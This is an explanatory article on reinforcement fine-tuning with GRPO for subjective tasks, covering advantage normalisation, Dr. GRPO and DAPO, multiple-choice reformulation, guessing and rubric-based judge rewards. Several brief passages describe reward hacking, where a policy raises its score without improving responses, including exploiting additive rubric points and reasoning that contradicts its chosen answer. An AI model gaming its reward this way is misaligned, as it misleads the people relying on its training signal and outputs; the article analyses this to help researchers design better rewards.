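# Reinforcement fine-tuning with GRPO on subjective, open-ended tasks

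## How GRPO works and what it needs from a reward

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models. For each training prompt, the model writes several responses, a reward function scores them, and the algorithm makes the above-average responses more likely and the below-average ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning, and most of what researchers know about it still comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. More recently, researchers have applied it to tasks that no program can check, such as personal advice and creative writing.

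### The language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and collects a reward, and its rule for choosing actions is called a policy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe text generation in these terms in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the next state. Writing stops when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches the length limit. The language model is therefore the policy, and one complete response sampled from it is called a rollout.

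Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce responses that someone else wrote. Reinforcement fine-tuning trains the model on its own rollouts and needs only a way to score them. This is useful for advice or fiction, where it is often easier to recognise a good response than to write one.

The older way to get a score is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise. The paper named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), credits it with eliminating the subjectivity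 and the data-collection cost of human preferences. This is true of the reward, but only because the method is limited to tasks with outcomes that can be checked.

Even in mathematics, making answers checkable takes some work. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite competition problems so that every answer was an integer, which a simple rule can compare with the stored answer. For example, if the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the new problem asked for $a+b+c$. They used a rule instead of a reward model to avoid reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving its responses.

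GRPO works with either learned or verifiable rewards. The original experiments used scores from a trained reward model, although that model had learned from rule-checked answers. GRPO became closely associated with verifiable rewards only later.

### One training step

GRPO is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a value model to predict how much reward to expect from a given point in the text, and reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. This takes a lot of memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) counts four models that have to be held in memory at once. GRPO drops the value model and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of several attempts at the same prompt.

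One step goes as follows.

1. Take a prompt $q$ and sample a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the current policy. Keep a frozen copy of that policy, $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$.
2. Score each rollout, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage.
4. Assign that advantage to every token in the rollout, and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

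The advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. *MemCalib* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use memory, sets it to $10^{-6}$. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a good sentence in a poor story gets the same negative advantage as the sentences around it.

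The policy then maximises this objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and sampled groups, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $t$ counts through them. The ratio

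$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{i,t}}{\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

compares two probabilities of the same token, token $t$ of rollout $i$, given the prompt and the tokens before it: $\pi_{i,t}$ under the policy in training and $\pi^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ under the frozen copy. The function clip holds this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than when the model sampled it, a further increase adds nothing to the objective. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. Clipping matters only when the trainer makes several updates from one batch of rollouts. At the first update the two policies are identical and every ratio is 1, and Shao and colleagues made just one update per batch.

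The last term is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Its size comes from an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$D_{i,t} = u_{i,t} - \log u_{i,t} - 1, \qquad u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}}{\pi_{i,t}}$$

Here $\pi^{\text{ref}}_{i,t}$ is the probability of the same token under the reference policy. The estimate is zero when both policies give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Shao and colleagues set it to 0.04 and sampled 64 rollouts per question.

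Many later projects set $\beta$ to zero, which removes the penalty. Liu and colleagues justify this by the type of reward used. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, so in RLHF the penalty helps keep the policy's outputs within the range the model can score reliably. A rule that compares final answers doesn't have this limitation, so the penalty can be dropped. On subjective tasks, the scores usually come from a model, so this argument no longer applies. TRL, a popular open-source library, still sets $\beta$ to zero by default, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation cites work on mathematical reasoning to explain why. Anyone who keeps that default for creative writing is relying on a justification from a different setting.

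### Eight rollouts, one success

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a prompt, and one earns reward 1 while seven earn 0. The mean is 0.125. The squared deviations add up to 0.875; dividing by $G-1 = 7$ and taking the root gives a sample standard deviation of about 0.354. The successful rollout therefore gets an advantage of $0.875/0.354 \approx 2.47$ and each of the others $-0.125/0.354 \approx -0.35$. The eight numbers sum to zero, so the push towards the one success equals the combined push away from the seven failures. (Some authors divide by $G$ instead of $G-1$, which gives 2.65 and −0.38. The proportions stay the same.)

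If four of the eight responses had succeeded, each success would have received an advantage of only about 0.94. GRPO reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

Now let all eight rollouts earn the same reward. Every $r_i$ equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the update. It makes no difference whether the eight responses were all superb or all dreadful. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, turn this into an exact statement for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, the update for that prompt is

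$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the successful rollouts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ the same for the failures. The factor in front is the group's standard deviation (with division by $G$). For eight rollouts it is 0.5 when they split evenly, 0.33 when one succeeds, and 0 when they all agree. The result covers the first update after sampling and leaves the KL penalty aside.

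Groups in which every response gets the same reward give no signal, and they are common. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ responses succeed or all fail is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. At a 5% success rate, that is about 66% for a group of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would give no signal, and with groups of 64, 17% still would give none. Roitman advises keeping only prompts that the current policy passes 20 to 80% of the time, and filtering again as the policy improves.

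Throwing out the uniform groups can bias the mean reward of the groups that remain. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, any group of eight with a success in it has a mean of at least 0.125, well above the true 0.05, so the successful rollout looks less exceptional than it is. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct answers to hard prompts receive too small an advantage on average in the remaining groups. The paper extends the analysis to the continuous scores between 0 and 1 that many judges produce, where selecting groups by how much their scores differ can also distort the mean.

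The advantages also stay the same if somebody adds a constant $c$ to every reward in the group, or multiplies them all by a positive number $a$. Writing $\bar{r}$ for the mean and $s$ for the standard deviation,

$$\frac{(a r_i + c) - (a\bar{r} + c)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

The constant cancels in the numerator, and the multiplier cancels between the numerator and denominator. If a judge (a language model that scores responses) gives one response 7 out of 10 and the other seven responses 6 each, the advantages are 2.47 and −0.35, the same as in the example above. They are also the same if the judge gives one response 10 and the rest 1.

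GRPO normalizes scores within each group, which helps with subjective tasks. Nobody has to define what a 7 means, and a harsh judge does no harm if it is equally harsh on every response in the group. But normalization also removes the size of the gap between scores, so a trivial difference can produce as large an update as a huge one, even if it is only random error.

*EFRame* (2025) describes a version of this problem that arises when a reward adds a small bonus, say for brevity, to a main score for accuracy. If all the rollouts in a group are wrong, their accuracy scores tie and only the bonus varies. Suppose one of eight wrong answers gets a brevity bonus of 0.01 and the others get none. Its advantage is then 2.47, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. The paper recommends using binary rewards wherever possible, but that is hard to do when grading short stories.

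GRPO works by comparing rollouts. Before the division by the standard deviation, its update can be rewritten as an average over all pairs of rollouts, where each pair pushes the policy towards the higher-scoring rollout in proportion to the difference in reward. Similarly, *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the gradient is a U-statistic, an estimator that averages one function over all small subsets of a sample, and uses this to derive a formula for the best group size.

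### Dr. GRPO and DAPO

Liu and colleagues found two biases in the original formula. The first comes from the factor $1/L_i$, which spreads a rollout's advantage over its length. If two failed rollouts both have an advantage of −0.35, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000, each token of the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets. Training therefore favors longer failed rollouts. The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to prompts where nearly every rollout gets the same reward.

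Their variant, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. In a comparison on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, rollouts under plain GRPO kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on test benchmarks much shorter. A practical guide, *What Broke & Why* (2026), recommends the change when responses get longer without becoming more accurate. The length bias may matter more on subjective tasks. Whenever a judge's scores differ within a group, some rollouts fall below the mean, even if all of them are good, and plain GRPO penalizes the padded ones less per token.

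It is less clear whether the extra weight from the standard deviation is a fault. In a simulation with a very simple policy (one parameter per prompt), Bay and Yearick found that ordinary GRPO raised the hardest quarter of prompts to an average success rate of 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the size of the update also depends on the raw scale of the reward, so marking the same answers out of 10 instead of out of 1 makes the update ten times as large.

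DAPO leaves the advantage formula alone and changes four things around it:

- It raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Under the old limit a token with probability 0.01 could climb only to 0.012 before clipping stopped the push, which held back unusual choices of words.
- It discards prompts on which all rollouts succeed or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups.
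- It averages the loss over all tokens in the group and not rollout by rollout, so that long rollouts carry their full weight.
- It phases in a penalty as a response nears the maximum length, where previously a sound answer could lose everything by being cut off.

Yu and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with all their changes. The last change, discarding the uniform groups, gave the largest gain, from 42% to 50%, though the order in which they added the changes may have affected the size of each gain. Judges' graded scores seldom tie exactly, so anyone using this filter with judges has to decide how small a spread to treat as a tie.

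Hugging Face's current defaults combine different versions of GRPO. They use groups of eight rollouts, divide by the group's standard deviation as in the original, average over tokens as in DAPO, and apply no KL penalty. A training run called GRPO may therefore differ from the 2024 formula in several ways.

### What makes a task subjective

Theoretical work on GRPO often assumes that each question has a unique correct answer. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) makes this assumption and notes that it is common in the field. The assumption doesn't hold for a request for help with telling one's parents about a move abroad. Several very different replies could be good, and which one is best depends on the person asking, since a blunt script suits one family but would go badly in another. Even two thoughtful readers who know the family equally well may disagree about which reply is best.

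A task is subjective to the extent that it has more than one good answer, the quality of an answer depends on the user, and competent evaluators disagree. Subjective tasks differ somewhat from tasks that are hard to check. A simple program may be unable to check a proof written in ordinary prose, even though the proof is either right or wrong. A program can easily confirm that a sonnet has fourteen lines, but that is little evidence that the sonnet is good. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to writing, uses the broader term "non-verifiable" in its title.

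GRPO formally requires only that the reward give each rollout one score, and that scores within a group differ according to quality. Because GRPO computes advantages within each group, scores need not mean the same thing from one prompt to the next, and no response has to be correct in any absolute sense. The second requirement is hard to meet on subjective tasks, where people may not agree on what quality is.

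Apart from reward models trained on human preferences, there are three main sources of rewards. The first is an answer key. Someone rewrites the open question as multiple choice and marks one option as correct, so a rule can check the policy's choice. The second is a judge that scores each response separately, with or without written criteria. The third is a judge that compares responses from the same group, with the results converted into rewards. Comparison is closest to how GRPO uses rewards, since GRPO also measures each response against its group. But a group of eight contains 28 pairs, so judging all of them takes far more calls than scoring each response once.

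## Turning an open question into multiple choice

GRPO can train on an open question without a judge if someone first rewrites the question as multiple choice. For example, if the request is for a short poem about autumn, someone collects two or more candidate poems, and a person or a model decides which is best. A script then shuffles the candidates, labels them A, B and so on, and places them in a new prompt asking which one best answers the request. The policy reasons and then names a letter. A rule gives a reward of 1 if that letter matches the recorded one and 0 otherwise. The script shuffles the poems because if the best one always came first, the policy could earn full reward by always answering A.

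The check is exact because it only compares two letters, but that doesn't make the answer key sound. The key records which poem somebody preferred. If the annotators tended to pick the longer poem, the reward will favour longer poems, and a policy with better taste than the annotators will lose reward when it disagrees with them. The key also marks only the better of the two poems, and both may be poor.

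RLHF has produced large datasets of triples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Each triple is already a two-option question, with the chosen response as the correct answer. Personal advice also fits this format, and PersonaMem-v2, a dataset for training personalised assistants, uses multiple-choice questions.

### VMR-RLVR

Zhang, Ding and colleagues at Baidu (2025) tried this method, which they call VMR-RLVR, on general chat and creative writing in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*. They turned about 20,000 triples from three preference datasets into questions with two options. The prompt tells the policy to act as an expert evaluator and put its answer, A or B, in a box.

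The training set excluded trivial questions, defined as those the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. The filter had no lower limit, so questions on which the model nearly always picks the rejected response stayed in. Some of these are presumably hard, while others may have a doubtful answer key, and a low pass rate is consistent with either. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

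In early runs on multiple choice alone, the policy's responses were very short and stayed short. The published curves compare lengths on each run's own training prompts, so part of the difference simply reflects that a letter is shorter than an essay. Still, Zhang and colleagues considered the collapse serious enough to change the objective. They added ordinary prompts, about 1,000 of them, on which the policy writes a full response and a reward model scores it:

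$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{match}] + 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[R(y \mid x)]$$

The first term is the average reward on the multiple-choice questions. In the second, $R(y \mid x)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. So the method still needs a reward model, but only for a small share of the data.

The comparison was with training on reward-model scores throughout, using the same number of samples and the same computing budget. These are the averages over seven benchmarks:

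| Starting model | Before training | Reward-model training | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The third is not, and its gain over reward-model training was only 0.50, with slightly worse results under VMR-RLVR on three of the seven benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues infer that the method depends on strong reasoning ability. This is plausible, but they tested only one non-reasoning model.

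Judges score five of the seven benchmarks: MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2.0, WildBench, Creative Writing v3 and the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0. The other two, IFEval and the instruction-following part of LiveBench, use rules to check whether responses follow explicit instructions. On the 14B reasoning model, VMR-RLVR beat reward-model training by about 1.3 points on each of the rule-checked benchmarks and by 10.6 on AlpacaEval. Because the average combines raw scores on different scales, AlpacaEval alone accounts for nearly half of the 3.29-point advantage in the average. Response length probably doesn't explain the advantage. Judges often prefer longer responses, but the two methods produced responses of similar length.

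A second pair of runs on the 14B model makes the result harder to interpret. These runs took the reward model's prompts from the preference datasets, while the main runs used a broader collection of questions, role-play and writing tasks. In the second pair, reward-model training averaged 33.85 and VMR-RLVR averaged 35.60. The two VMR-RLVR runs used the same multiple-choice questions and differed only in the 1,000 or so reward-model prompts, yet their averages differ by 5.16 points, which is more than VMR-RLVR's lead over reward-model training in either pair. The main comparison has no run on the 1,000 broader prompts alone, so it is unclear how much of the main VMR-RLVR run's 40.76 average, if any, comes from the multiple-choice questions.

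The same caution applies to the comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), the standard way to train on preference triples. DPO raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without sampling rollouts. On the same triples it scored 33.77, about 7 points below the best VMR-RLVR run. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to DPO learning from text that the model did not write. But the DPO run also had no reward-model prompts, and it scored less than 2 points below the VMR-RLVR run whose prompts all came from the preference data.

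### What a guess earns

A policy is much more likely to pick the right letter by chance than to write a good poem by chance. If it guesses among $K$ options, it is right with probability $1/K$. With four options, eight rollouts are all wrong about 10% of the time ($0.75^8$) and almost never all right, so a policy that understands nothing about the poems still gets mixed rewards in about 90% of groups. A typical group has two correct guesses, each with an advantage of 1.62, and six wrong ones at −0.54. GRPO then makes every token of the correct rollouts more likely, including whatever reasoning came before the letter. With ten options, the share of mixed groups falls to 57%. With two options and 16 rollouts, as in VMR-RLVR, practically every group is mixed.

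Filters based on pass rates don't catch guessing. DAPO discards prompts on which all rollouts get the same reward, but this seldom happens when the policy guesses. Roitman's rule of keeping prompts with a 20 to 80% pass rate would keep a four-option question that the policy answers correctly 25% of the time by chance.

If lucky guesses are unrelated to the content of the reasoning, they don't favour any particular kind of reasoning, and over many questions the updates they cause partly cancel and leave noise. Guessing does more lasting damage by shrinking the reward gap between good and bad reasoning. Suppose careful rollouts always find the right option and careless ones guess among four. Careless rollouts then average a reward of 0.25 instead of 0, so the gap that GRPO learns from shrinks from 1 to 0.75.

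A model's reasoning can contradict the letter it chooses. In a transcript from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained only on multiple choice compares two recipes for herb tea, decides that the first is more straightforward and better suited to the instruction, and then boxes B. If B was the correct answer, the reward reinforced reasoning that favored A. The prompt was muddled, though, asking for a number in one place and a letter in another.

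Subtracting the chance rate from the reward, so that guessing averages a reward of zero, has no effect under GRPO. With four options, a right answer would score 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. Every rollout in the group has the same number of options, so the same constant is subtracted from every reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels it.

Ma, Weng and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate correction in *PhysFieldBench*, a multiple-choice benchmark on reading images of physical fields such as airflow. Their reward is 1 for a right answer, $-1/(K-1)$ for a wrong one and −1 for a response with no valid option in it. Guessing among the valid options averages exactly zero. If $r$ is the plain reward of 1 or 0, the corrected reward for a valid answer is

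$$r' = \frac{K}{K-1}\,r - \frac{1}{K-1}$$

This only rescales and shifts the plain reward, and *MO-GRPO* (2025) and *ViRA* (2026) both prove that such changes don't affect GRPO's advantages. The correction therefore does nothing about guessing. Its only remaining effect is the extra penalty for invalid responses, and with two options even that disappears, because a wrong answer also receives −1. Training still raised the score on held-out tasks from 22.3 to 33.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

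Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't make the idea work. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies a different rescaling of right-or-wrong rewards and finds that it no longer cancels out when the trainer only subtracts the mean. Here the multiplier $K/(K-1)$ would remain, which is 2 for a two-option question and 1.14 for an eight-option one, so the questions that are easiest to guess would get the most weight.

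By the same algebra, the weight of 0.1 in VMR-RLVR would cancel if the trainer applied it to the reward model's scores before GRPO normalises them. It has an effect if the trainer applies it to the loss instead.

### Weak options

Guessing is a crude shortcut, and a policy can often do better by ruling out the options that look bad. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*. They write the chance that flawed reasoning still ends at the right option as

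$$(1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ the weight of random guessing. The quantity $s$ measures how strongly the policy leans towards the right option in spite of its flawed reasoning, because the wrong options (the distractors) are easy to dismiss. Adding options shrinks the second term. Better distractors shrink $s$.

One experiment tested the effect of distractors using exam questions with up to ten options. Each question was cut down to the right answer and one distractor, whose strength was measured by how often a model chose it when the model answered wrongly. After GRPO training on these two-option questions, the policies were tested on the ten-option versions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% after training with the weakest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the strongest. For Qwen2-7B the figures were 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%.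 So the weakest distractors lowered scores compared with random ones, while the strongest raised them only slightly. With weak distractors, the policies soon answered many questions correctly in every rollout, and their responses got shorter.

They also measured lucky successes directly. DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged responses that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, and people verified the labels. These responses made up 24% of the sample when questions had two options and 9.5% when they had ten. On a set of medical exam questions, replacing weak distractors cut the share from 26% to 11%.

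The replacement procedure generates a new distractor, tests whether the policy picks it more often than the weakest existing one, and swaps them if it does. After seven rounds, average accuracy on five medical tests was 42.6% for Qwen2-7B, compared with 40.9% after training on the original questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 51.9% compared with 49.5%.

This probably wouldn't work for poems. A generated distractor is sometimes the right answer under another name, such as "thiamine" where the key has "vitamin B1". Guo and colleagues checked for equivalent meanings and found at least one such distractor in 222 of 5,000 questions. No similar check exists for taste. If the policy keeps choosing a rejected poem, that poem may be a strong distractor, or it may be the better poem. Making the options closer in quality removes the shortcut, but people disagree most about such options, and the key is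 least reliable there.

According to Guo and colleagues, the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5 avoided multiple-choice questions by either discarding them or converting them back into open questions with a checkable answer. This doesn't work for subjective tasks, which were turned into multiple choice because the open version has no answer to check.

### Recognising a good response and writing one

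Someone who asks for a poem needs the model to write one, so training it to choose between two poems is useful here only if that practice also improves its writing.

Models may be better at recognising good writing than at producing it in a first draft. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) finds that a model can pick, from several of its own creative responses, one that is better than it produces on a single draw, and that the advantage grows with model size and the number of samples. The paper then uses the model's own judgements as a reward for newly written text. VMR-RLVR less directly trains the policy to judge writing, in the expectation that the policy's own writing will improve too.

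The cleanest tests of that route come from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only to say whether their own solutions were correct, and compared them with models trained to solve the problems. On six benchmarks, the three models trained to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4%, from smallest to largest, while those trained to solve averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. Training to judge therefore worked about as well as training to solve, and the largest model needed only a quarter as many tokens. Training to solve did not reliably make the models better judges. Their accuracy at judging another model's solutions changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points.

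Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) are more cautious. In *JudgeRLVR*, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model first to judge mathematical solutions and then to write them. The model scored 79.8% on five mathematics benchmarks with both stages and 75.9% with judging alone, and they conclude that better judging does not reliably produce better solutions. Their baselines soften this conclusion, because training on judging alone did almost as well as ordinary training on solving, which raised the model's score from 74.0% to 76.1%.

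Learning to judge answers may improve a model's own answers more in mathematics than in other subjects, though. One way to judge a solution is to work through the problem, so a model that practises judging also practises solving, but it can choose between two poems without writing one. Chen, Wang and colleagues also sampled solutions from the model during training, which kept the exercise close to its current mistakes, whereas VMR-RLVR uses fixed responses from existing datasets.

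The amount the policy has to write also seems to matter. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and rewrote them in easier formats. They fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the easier versions, then retested it on the original problems. It solved 11.1% of them after training on questions with four options, 15.5% after ten options, and 18.9% after a fill-in format that revealed some digits of the answer. Even in the multiple-choice versions, the model had to write out the answer itself, not just its letter.

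Guessing may explain part of that ordering. The model got 33.8% of the four-option questions right, compared with 25% expected by chance. If it could solve some questions and guessed at random on the rest, it could solve about 12% of them, and roughly two-thirds of the "correct" solutions it then learned from were lucky guesses.

Evidence from supervised training on factual questions supports the same conclusion. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that training on multiple choice alone mainly improved multiple-choice accuracy and hardly changed how often a model could answer the same question in all four tested formats, one of which was open-ended. Training on all four formats raised the share of questions that one 9-billion-parameter model could answer in every format from 12.1% to 19.6%.

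*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on open-ended quality because it varies the training prompts and the type of reward separately. Rewarding correct answers to web questions gave a length-adjusted score of 35.1 on AlpacaEval 2. Scoring responses to web questions with a reward model gave 47.8, and doing the same on chat prompts gave 61.2. The result doesn't transfer directly to VMR-RLVR, whose answer keys concern quality rather than facts, but it is consistent with the 5-point gain VMR-RLVR got from about 1,000 broader writing prompts. The small part of training in which the policy writes full responses may account for much of the improvement.

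## Scoring responses with a judge and a rubric

A judge can score written responses directly, so the task doesn't have to be converted to multiple choice. Suppose a user wants a condolence letter for a colleague whose father has died, and mentions meeting the father once, when he talked all evening about his tomato plants. The policy writes a group of letters. A program puts each letter into a prompt for the judge, along with the user's request and grading instructions. The judge replies with a short text, and the program extracts a numerical score from it.

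The simplest instruction to the judge is to give each response one overall grade. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Scale AI, used this as a baseline. The judge rated each response from 1 (very poor) to 10 (excellent), and a program rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1. The rescaling makes no difference under GRPO.

The judge can also read material that the policy never sees. In a second baseline, the judge compared each response with a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also hides its source material from the policy, so the policy has to produce the content and the judge only has to check it. Comparison with a reference suits medical questions better than letters of condolence, because a good letter may look nothing like the reference.

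A rubric replaces the overall grade with a list of criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes analytic rubrics, which grade several dimensions of quality on a scale, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a yes-or-no question. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the atomic kind. It calls the judge once per criterion, and the judge returns a yes or no with a short justification. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) can also give half credit. Scoring 16 letters on eight criteria takes 128 calls with a separate call for each criterion, compared with 16 for an overall grade.

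### The weighted sum

Suppose a rubric has $m$ criteria. Criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, which is negative if it describes something to avoid, and $s_i$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. The usual reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) defines it, is

$$R = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

The denominator is the most points a response can earn, and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here is an invented rubric for the condolence letter, with a judge's verdicts on four rollouts:

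| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death and offers sympathy | 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Uses the user's own memory of the father | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Offers a specific kind of help | 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Fits on a card | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Looks for a bright side in the death | −3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Points out of 14 | | 14 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
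| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Advantage | | 1.20 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −1.20 |

All four letters meet the first and fourth criteria, so those two have no effect on the advantages, even though the first has the largest weight. Letter B mentions the tomato plants but adds that at least the father is no longer suffering. Letter C offers to take over the colleague's meetings but could be about anybody's father. With these weights, training favours C over B. If the penalty were 1 point instead of 3, B and C would tie at the group's mean and both would have an advantage of zero. Plenty of grieving people would prefer B, but whoever sets the weights decides which letter training favours.

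A penalty can also be written as a positive criterion, such as "does not look for a bright side" with weight +3. Compared with a −3 penalty, this adds 3 points to every letter's total and changes the denominator, but GRPO's normalisation cancels both changes. The two versions give identical advantages unless a total falls below zero, where clipping can give a bad letter the same score as a worse one.

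But a criterion's wording has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues gave such criteria, which they call pitfalls, a positive weight of 0.9 when adding up verdicts, on the grounds that they were worded positively. Yet one of their published examples, for a question about dosing sodium bicarbonate, reads "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast. A judge that applied this literally would mark it as met when a response left out the risks, and the positive weight would then reward the omission.

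Adding up points also lets a response make up for missing something essential by meeting several easy criteria, and a policy can learn to exploit this.

### One verdict or many

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and a program computes the weighted sum. They set the weights by category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with its category labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing numerical weights, but a low rating doesn't show which criterion the response failed.

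"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each prompt had its own rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, did best overall. It beat overall grading without a rubric by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over grading against a reference answer was small. A fixed list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise, helpful) did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The generic list would probably do even worse on condolence letters, because most of them are already concise and correct.

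A smaller experiment, which took its training prompts from HealthBench itself and tested on 1,000 held-out conversations, shows more clearly where the gains come from. All three rubric runs used implicit aggregation.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall grade | 23.9% |
| Overall grade, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
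| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from human experts | 34.8% |

A rubric written without a reference answer helped about as much as showing the judge the reference directly. Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric run beat the reference-answer baseline by 0.3 points, which they describe as significantly surpassing it. Using the rubric and the reference together added about 4 points over using either one alone.

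The details of the rubric mattered less than its coverage. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing only the pitfalls didn't change the score, and removing only the category labels raised it to 38.8%. One possible explanation for the pitfalls result is that models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

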